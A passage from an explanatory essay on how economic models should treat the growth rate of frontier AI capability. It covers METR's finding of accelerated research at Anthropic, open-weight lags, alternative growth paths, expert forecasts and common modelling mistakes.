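METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. The result counts against the strictest version of the compute argument, in which more productive researchers achieve nothing without extra compute. But Anthropic's compute was still growing throughout, so the investigation can't show what AI researchers would achieve if that growth stopped.

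### Redactions and disagreements

Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose that they relied on redacted material. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR itself thinks ideal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's team disagreed internally on some points, and that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but receives model access and usage credits from AI companies. In METR's favour, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

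Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what drives the speedup would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

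Anthropic's own estimates had been lower than METR's, partly because METR's figure includes newer, unreleased models. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The system card for Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7 times.

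The two positions differ less than they seem to. METR's "twice as fast" compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, while Anthropic's August statement compares research with AI to research without it. On the second comparison, METR's numbers give a speedup of about 1.7, which is also less than two.

A more serious objection is that public data show hardly any acceleration. The best public ECI score rose by just under 15 points a year both before and after GPT-5. In the spring, Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was well within the uncertainty around the existing trend at 50% reliability, and on or slightly below the trend at 80%. Even thezvi, who considers the acceleration obvious, accepts that public models alone would support a one-off step at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace, but he argues that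 the unreleased models no longer fit that account.

METR also warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the doubling could be Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and the frontier as a whole would have accelerated less. An investigation with similar access at OpenAI or Google would help a lot in checking this.

Thezvi's naive extrapolation suggests that fully automated AI research may be less than a year away, and he quotes Todd, who finds it plausible that Anthropic will be close to it by the end of 2027. Cunningham and colleagues point out that full automation wouldn't by itself produce a self-sustaining acceleration, since ideas could still get harder to find faster than AI systems could find them. They cite an August 2025 forecasting study in which experts gave a median 20% chance, and skilled forecasters 8%, that effective compute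 would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Those forecasts predate the period in which METR found the acceleration.

### Fast progress on some tasks only

Anthropic's index mostly covers tasks that software can check, so it may overstate progress on the messier work that interests economists. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which raise output in the wider economy. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research requires only narrow capabilities, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness to a hospital or a law firm grew no faster than before.

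At the pace Merali measured, professionals' output per hour would double in 8.3 years. If all frontier models now improved twice as fast and the whole gain carried over to professional work, it would double in about 4.2 years. If none of the gain carried over, it would still take 8.3 years. A five-year doubling of output per hour falls between these two figures, so a modeller who uses it may be assuming a feedback inside AI labs that Merali's data hardly include.

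### Rivals, followers and deliberate slowdowns

Competition between leading developers is another feedback. A lab that expects its rival to release a better model has a reason to spend more, and so does the rival. Gan's model of competing labs has this structure because the winner takes the prize while all the labs share the risk. If a policy in a long-run model changed the number of leading labs or the size of the prize, it would also change how fast the frontier moves. McCandlish's reason for the redactions is some evidence that developers watch each other this closely, since a roadmap would do harm only if other developers followed it.

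Followers affect the frontier through prices. Suppose a leader earns most of its profit from a model before cheaper copies appear. If copies arrive after six months instead of twelve, the leader has roughly half as long to recover its costs, and investors may fund a smaller successor. The effect could also go the other way, because a leader whose old models lose value quickly has more reason to release new ones. Nobody has a good estimate of the net effect. A single follower is usually too small for this to matter, but a worldwide subsidy for open-weight AI would change all followers at once, so a model of that subsidy can't ignore the effect just because each follower is small.

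Governments, firms and local residents can also slow progress on purpose. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, which is little compared with what the largest firms now spend in a single year. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve AI models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. METR was partway through its investigation at the time, and the pace it measured in October was still about double the earlier one.

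The effect of a slowdown in a long-run model depends on whether it delays progress or lowers the growth rate. Under a five-year doubling, a six-month pause followed by normal growth leaves capability permanently 7% below where it would have been. If capability doubles every four months, the same pause leaves it 65% lower. A modeller who assumes a slow fixed rate is therefore also assuming that pauses hardly matter. If people slow development in response to what AI systems have done, as Amodei proposed, the growth rate also depends on capability, and faster growth could lead to restrictions that slow it.

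### When a fixed rate assumes the answer

*Managing the Human Fallback* passes the test easily, because a single firm's spending on its workers' skills can't affect the frontier. Most models of one country's wages, schools or public services also pass, unless the country is home to a leading developer. In all these models, the rate may still be wrong or change over time, but nothing in the model should affect it.

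The rate shouldn't be treated as exogenous in Zhang and Zhang's model of competing AI developers. The frontier grows at 10% a year whatever the firms invest, although firms like these advance it. A developer in the model can fall behind by cutting research, but the frontier grows at the same rate even if all of them cut research. The model can reasonably show who gains from given progress, but not how competition affects progress, because the fixed rate rules out any effect.

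In Chen's model, labour's share of income collapses if growth exceeds a certain rate, partly because falling wages reduce demand. But weaker demand could also reduce AI companies' revenue, and with it the investment behind the growth. If growth then fell back below the threshold, the collapse might not happen. A fixed rate rules out this feedback, so the result is best read as what happens if the fall in demand doesn't reduce AI investment.

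In world growth models, feedback matters more for some results than others. Restrepo's result about labour's share doesn't depend on the growth rate, so feedback can change its timing but not overturn it. Feedback does affect the growth rate itself. The earlier calculation of a 2.7-year doubling of the time horizon after the investment boom had compute spending growing at 3% a year with the economy. If AI raised economic growth to 15% and compute spending kept pace, the doubling time would fall to about 2.1 years. A fixed rate is a tolerable simplification in a model where AI adds a percentage point or two to growth, but in one where AI transforms growth, it leaves out part of AI's effect on growth.

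The clearest misuse of a fixed rate is in models of frontier regulation. Suppose a modeller wants to know whether a limit on training compute would give governments more time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. If the model assumes that frontier capability grows at a fixed 14.9% a year, the limit can impose costs but can't delay those capabilities, so the modeller will reject it whatever the values of the other parameters.

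## Putting the rate into a long-run model and testing the results

A modeller who has chosen a measure and treats the frontier as exogenous still has to choose the shape of its path. Quite different paths can average a doubling every five years, and they differ most over the next decade.

### Four ways to write the path

The constant rate, F(t) = F₀e^{gt}, suits results that depend on a distant level of capability or on the growth rate itself. It works less well in the near term, at least for measures that have recently grown much faster, such as the time horizon.

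A second path starts at the recent pace and slows down:

$$g(t) = g_\infty + (g_0 - g_\infty)e^{-kt}, \qquad F(t) = F_0\exp\!\left[g_\infty t + \frac{g_0-g_\infty}{k}\left(1-e^{-kt}\right)\right].$$

Here g₀ is today's growth rate, g∞ is the rate growth eventually settles at, and k sets how quickly growth falls from g₀ toward g∞. This form is the natural choice for anyone who expects the investment boom to end, and g∞ can be taken from the earlier estimates of growth after investment levels off.

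The fast early growth permanently raises the level of capability. In the long run, the path is higher than constant growth at g∞ by a factor of e^{(g₀−g∞)/k}. If growth slows from a seven-month to a five-year doubling and the excess growth rate halves every two years, that factor is 21. If the excess halves every four years, the factor is about 430. Nobody knows k, so the long-run level depends heavily on a guess.

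The third path is an S-curve with a ceiling:

$$F(t) = \frac{F_{\max}}{1 + (F_{\max}/F_0 - 1)\,e^{-rt}},$$

where r is close to the initial growth rate if the ceiling is far away. It suits quantities that have a limit, such as the share of tasks AI can do. For an open-ended measure the ceiling is another guess.

The fourth path has a random rate. The modeller draws g once for each run of the model and does many runs. This differs from Farmer and Lafond's random walk, where yearly shocks around a single drift make forecast errors widen, because here the doubt is about the rate itself. If g follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, then

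$$\text{median } F = F_0e^{\mu t}, \qquad \text{mean } F = F_0e^{\mu t + s^2t^2/2}.$$

A small chance of fast growth soon dominates the mean. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a five-year doubling and a 10% chance of a two-year doubling. After thirty years the mean is about 3,300 times today's capability, and the two-year case accounts for 98% of it. Averaging the two rates before compounding would give only 119 times. A modeller should therefore run the model at each rate and then average the results.

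| Path | After 5 years | After 10 | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant five-year doubling | 2× | 4× | 16× | 64× |
| Seven-month doubling slowing to five years, excess halving every two years | 24× | 75× | 330× | 1,320× |
| S-curve with an initial doubling time of about seven months and a ceiling of 64 | 55× | 64× | 64× | 64× |
| Random rate: 90% five-year, 10% two-year (mean) | 2.4× | 6.8× | 117× | 3,300× |

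The first and third rows agree about 2056 and differ by a factor of 27 in five years' time.

### A published model with a fixed rate and random parameters

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, combines a fixed rate with random draws. Its growth model runs from 2025 to 2045 and compares an economy where AI only assists people with one where AI can also replace them. In the model, the price of compute falls 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level, then stays there.

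At that speed the price takes 28 years to reach the floor, eight years after the simulation ends, so the floor has no effect. But Epoch AI has found that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that pace the price would reach the floor around 2036 and stay flat for almost half of the simulation. The choice of rate therefore also determines whether the model has a plateau.

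Sytsma draws the more speculative parameters at random, including how many AI workers a unit of compute can run. On average, the economy with AI workers grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than the one without them. The median difference is lower, at 2.6 points, because explosive growth in some runs raises the average. In about 2% of runs, the economy with AI workers grows more slowly.

To find out which parameters matter, Sytsma uses a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the runs by parameter values to see which splits best predict the result. The two most important parameters are the number of AI workers per unit of compute and the share of output invested in compute. This method is worth copying, but it can't rank a rate that is the same in every run, however much the result depends on it. A modeller who wants to know whether g matters therefore has to vary g.

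### Whether five years can be a long-run average

A five-year doubling time gives six doublings over thirty years, a factor of 64. If the time horizon keeps doubling every seven months, it will double six times in three and a half years. The most common defence of the five-year rate is that it averages fast growth now and slow growth later, but in this case the average would be right only if progress then stopped completely until 2056.

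If the fast period ends sooner, there is room for some growth afterwards. For an average rate ḡ over H years, with growth at g₀ for the first T years, the rate in the remaining years has to be

$$g_{\text{after}} = \frac{\bar g H - g_0 T}{H - T}.$$

| The seven-month doubling lasts another | Doubling time needed for the rest of the thirty years |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.8 years |
| 2 years | 11 years |
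| 3 years | 32 years |
| 3.5 years | No growth at all |
| 4 years | Capability would have to fall |

Anyone who uses this defence is therefore forecasting that the current trend will end very soon, and should say so. The forecast could be right, but it is a much stronger claim than "progress will slow eventually", which few people dispute.

A five-year average doubling time is easier to defend over a longer horizon, but less useful. Suppose capability keeps doubling every seven months for four more years, then doubles every ten years. The average doubling time since 2026 would not reach five years until about 2091. Before then, a model with a constant five-year doubling would underestimate frontier capability.

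The objection is strong for some measures and fails for others:

| Measure | Recent doubling time | Time to use up six doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon, latest trend | 4 months | 2 years |
| Training compute, growing fivefold a year | 5.2 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% time horizon, 2019–2025 trend | 7 months | 3.5 years |
| 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work | About 19 months, very uncertain | 9.5 years |
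| Output per hour of professionals using AI | 8.3 years | 50 years |

Published projections for training compute already exceed a five-year doubling. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites forecasts that the compute used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits on energy, chips or data. At a five-year doubling, it would grow only 64-fold by 2056.

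Six doublings of the time horizon correspond to 30 points on the ECI, using the rule of thumb of five points per doubling. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures, the frontier gains 30 points in just over two years. Even at the slower pace of models without reasoning, it would take five years.

For output per hour, defending the five-year rate requires progress to speed up instead. If Merali's 8.3-year doubling time continues for ten years, output per hour must then double every 4.2 years for the thirty-year average to be five years. This is at least possible if AI systems become much better at working without supervision.

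### A follower that stays a few months behind

Many long-run models are about followers, and for them g matters through the size of the frontier's lead. If a follower is always L years behind, the lead is

$$\frac{F(t)}{F(t-L)} - 1 = e^{gL} - 1.$$

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the closed frontier by four months on average between January and May 2026. Its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, had no newer general estimate in late November. With a four-month lag, the frontier is 5% ahead if capability doubles every five years, 49% ahead if it doubles every seven months, and 100% ahead if it doubles every four months.

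Suppose a government will pay for its own frontier model only if that model would be at least 20% better than the best free one. Even if the government's costs and needs stay the same, the project falls well short of that threshold when capability doubles every five years and easily exceeds it when capability doubles every seven months.

The lag depends on how researchers measure it. Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model on each day and looks for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This rule is lenient because the open model only has to win in 5% of comparisons between resampled scores. Requiring it to have the higher score outright raises the lag to six months.

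The average gap was also 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gain takes about seven months, which is closer to the stricter figure. Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points. It may have widened slightly, but the difference is small enough to be noise.

Four months may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't tune their models for, and leading labs don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks to measure the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open one reaching it. The lag is 8–10 months on private benchmarks and 4–6 on public ones. Some of the private gap might come from outside companies running the open models badly, but the lag has grown since January 2025 on both kinds of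 benchmark.

The lag is similar for particular skills. Open-weight models trail by six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills and by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it found in earlier internal tests. Chinese models have also trailed American ones, by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

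| Lag | Lead at a five-year doubling | At a seven-month doubling | At a four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5% | 49% | 100% |
| 7 months | 8% | 100% | 240% |
| 10 months | 12% | 170% | 470% |
| 14 months | 18% | 300% | 1,030% |

At a five-year doubling, the lead stays under 20% even with the longest lag in the table. The government's decision in the first two columns therefore depends on g, not on which estimate of the open-weight lag is correct.

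All these estimates give the age of the closed models that today's open models match, which is the lag L needed in F(t − L). If the gap is growing, open models will take longer than L to match today's closed models.

Users of AI also lag behind the frontier. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. With a four-year delay, a hospital's AI would have 57% of frontier capability if capability doubled every five years, but less than 1% if it doubled every seven months.

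### Fixed lag or fixed ratio

The calculation above rests on an unstated assumption about how the lag would change if the frontier slowed, and that assumption matters more than any disagreement about the lag itself. Open-weight developers achieved their four-month lag while the frontier was moving very fast. If the frontier slowed to a five-year doubling, they might still be four months behind, or they might still be behind by the same proportion in capability.

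One argument for the same proportion comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. As chips and algorithms improve, it gets cheaper to reach a given level of performance, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But a given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. The leader benefits from this as much as anyone, so a leader with ten times the follower's budget stays ahead.

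The lag is then the time it takes for the cost of a given level of performance to fall tenfold. That is 1.5 years if the effective compute a dollar buys grows 4.5-fold a year, and 5.7 years if it grows 1.5-fold a year. Slower progress lengthens the lag but doesn't change the ratio of effective compute.

Imitation leads to the other answer. Suppose the follower's capability, f, grows only by copying, and copying closes the gap at a rate κ:

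$$\frac{d\ln f}{dt} = \kappa\,(\ln F - \ln f).$$

In the long run the follower grows at the frontier's rate, g, so the gap ln F − ln f settles at g/κ. Dividing the gap by g gives a lag of 1/κ, which doesn't depend on g. A lag of four months means κ = 3 per year.

With a five-year doubling and a fixed four-month lag, the lead is 5%. If the follower instead keeps the ratio that a four-month lag gives at a seven-month doubling, the lead stays at 49% and the lag grows to almost three years. Real followers both spend and copy, so the true lead is presumably between these two figures. A modeller who combines today's lag with slower future growth gets the smaller lead without having argued for it.

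Pilz and colleagues describe two further effects. Leaders have historically raised their spending faster than others, which widens the gap between them, while a ceiling on useful performance narrows it. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so being ahead on that task is worth almost nothing.

### A follower that catches up

Some models give the follower its own growth rate, h. If it starts out behind by a factor of R, it catches up after

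$$T = \frac{\ln R}{h - g}$$

years, provided h is greater than g. Take a follower that starts ten times behind and grows at a continuous rate of 0.30. It catches up in 14 years if g is 0.139 and in 46 years if g is 0.25. If g is 0.30 or more, it never does.

The result is also much more sensitive to g at some rates than at others. Raising g by 0.01 delays catching up by less than a year when g is 0.139, but by more than eleven years when g is 0.25. A sensitivity test that moves g by a few points around the baseline can therefore make the result look robust and still miss the rates at which the answer changes.

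A better test is to calculate the growth rate at which the conclusion changes. For the follower to catch up within thirty years, the break-even rate is 0.30 − (ln 10)/30, or 0.223, which is a doubling every 3.1 years. Judging whether the frontier is likely to double faster or slower than that is much easier than judging whether g is exactly 0.139.

This model has its own faults. After catching up, the follower overtakes the frontier and becomes the frontier itself, so treating g as exogenous no longer makes sense. The follower's growth rate also shouldn't be completely independent of g, because followers learn from leaders. If h rises by half of any increase in g above 0.139, the follower catches up in 22 years instead of 46 at g = 0.25. The reversal still occurs, but at a much higher rate, because the follower never catches up only if g is above about 0.46.

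### Using expert forecasts to choose the cases

Bengio and colleagues consider anything from a plateau to rapid acceleration plausible by 2030 and find little expert consensus about which outcome is most likely. They present four scenarios from the OECD, each with a historical analogue. The scenarios describe abilities and give no growth rates, so the last two columns below show one possible way to express them in terms of the time horizon.

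| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Analogue | Possible path | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Do tasks of several hours, with a lot of human support | Passenger aircraft speed, flat after 1960 | No further growth | 1× |
| Slows | Useful assistants on longer tasks, poor at learning new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s | Doubling every two to five years | 1.7–4× |
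| Continues | Do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law | Doubling every seven months | 116× |
| Accelerates | Match people who work remotely | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 | Each doubling 10% shorter than the last, starting at 5.5 months | About 800,000× |

A five-year doubling of the time horizon is at the bottom of the second row. It falls within the published range, but as a pessimistic case, not a central one. Starting from tasks of one working week, it produces month-long tasks in 2036, while a seven-month doubling does so by early 2028. (The horizon covers only well-specified tasks at 50% success, so either date flatters AI systems compared with the scenario's description.)

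The starting rate in the last row comes from the AI Futures Project. One of its forecasters gave 5.5 months as a median estimate of the current doubling time, deliberately slower than the most recent trend. The group's model has a separate parameter for how much harder each doubling is than the one before. If the first doubling takes D years and each later one takes d times as long as the last, n doublings take

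$$D\,\frac{d^n - 1}{d - 1}$$

years. With d at 1.1, there are about 21 doublings in thirty years. With d at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.6 years, which can't literally happen, so the formula must fail before then. A modeller can use it for the fast case only with some ceiling or slowdown added. It's still a useful warning that a change of 10% per doubling, far too small to detect in a few years of noisy data, separates rapid growth from an explosion.

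Panels of forecasters make dated predictions that others can check, and Bengio and colleagues report several from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its experts saw a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of the problems in the benchmark's hardest tier, which Epoch AI declared saturated in September 2026. A modeller who used the panel's median as the central case would have been years too slow. Still, the error concerns a mathematics benchmark, and the same experts may well be right that self-driving vehicles will remain rare in 2030.

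Skilled forecasters put the chance of a tripling of the pace at 8%, or 18% if AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. So they associate high capability with fast growth. A simulation that draws each period's growth at random, independently of the level already reached, will produce too few very high and very low outcomes.

### Why a date for general AI doesn't give a growth rate

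It is tempting to take a median forecast for general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, and work backwards to g. If general AI requires capability F* and arrives in T years, then

$$g = \frac{\ln(F^*/F_0)}{T}.$$

But the forecast supplies only T. Suppose a panel expects general AI in twenty years. If general AI needs 16 times today's capability, the doubling time is five years. If it needs 1,000 times, the doubling time is about two years, and for a million times, about one year. No panel has been asked for that multiple, and for most measures of capability nobody would know how to answer.

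The multiple may not exist. General AI could depend on something the chosen measure leaves out, such as learning from experience on the job, and a discovery could bring it about while the measured trend stays the same. Bengio and colleagues give a small example in which AI models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, with no comparable jump in model size.

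The forecast date also depends on how the milestone is defined. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "Automated Coder" and includes cost in the definition, so a system that matches human programmers at enormous expense doesn't count. Two forecasters could agree about the growth of capability and still differ by several years because one of them ignores cost. Forecast dates are better used as a check on the model. A path for F and an explicit threshold imply a date, and if that date is decades away from every published forecast, the modeller should be able to explain why.

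### Common mistakes and what to report

Most of the errors in this area leave a visible trace in a model's results:

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Entering 14.9% as a continuous rate | Capability after thirty years is 87 times today's, not 64 |
| Entering 13.9% as a yearly increase | Capability after thirty years is 50 times today's |
| Using the growth of the time horizon for workers' output | Output per worker more than triples every year |
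| Letting a measure with a ceiling keep doubling | Scores or shares of tasks exceed 100% |
| Starting slow growth today because growth will be slow later | New AI models pass the first year's forecast within weeks |
| Combining today's lag in months with a much slower frontier | The follower is almost level with the frontier from the first year |
| Including adoption in g and then modelling it separately | Run from 2023, the model predicts far more AI use than firms report |
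| Testing g only near the baseline | The conclusion survives every test but reverses at a rate other researchers use |

A paper that uses a five-year doubling, or any other fixed rate, should report:

- the measure that doubles, with its unit, starting date and, for the time horizon, success rate and task set;
- the rate as both a continuous rate and a doubling time, and the data or judgement behind it;
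- the path that the rate replaces, including when the current trend ends if the rate is supposed to be an average;
- how capability affects the outcome, with the elasticity;
- for followers, whether the lag or the ratio stays fixed;
- results for at least a plateau, the baseline and several more years of the recent trend;
- the value of g at which the main conclusion reverses.
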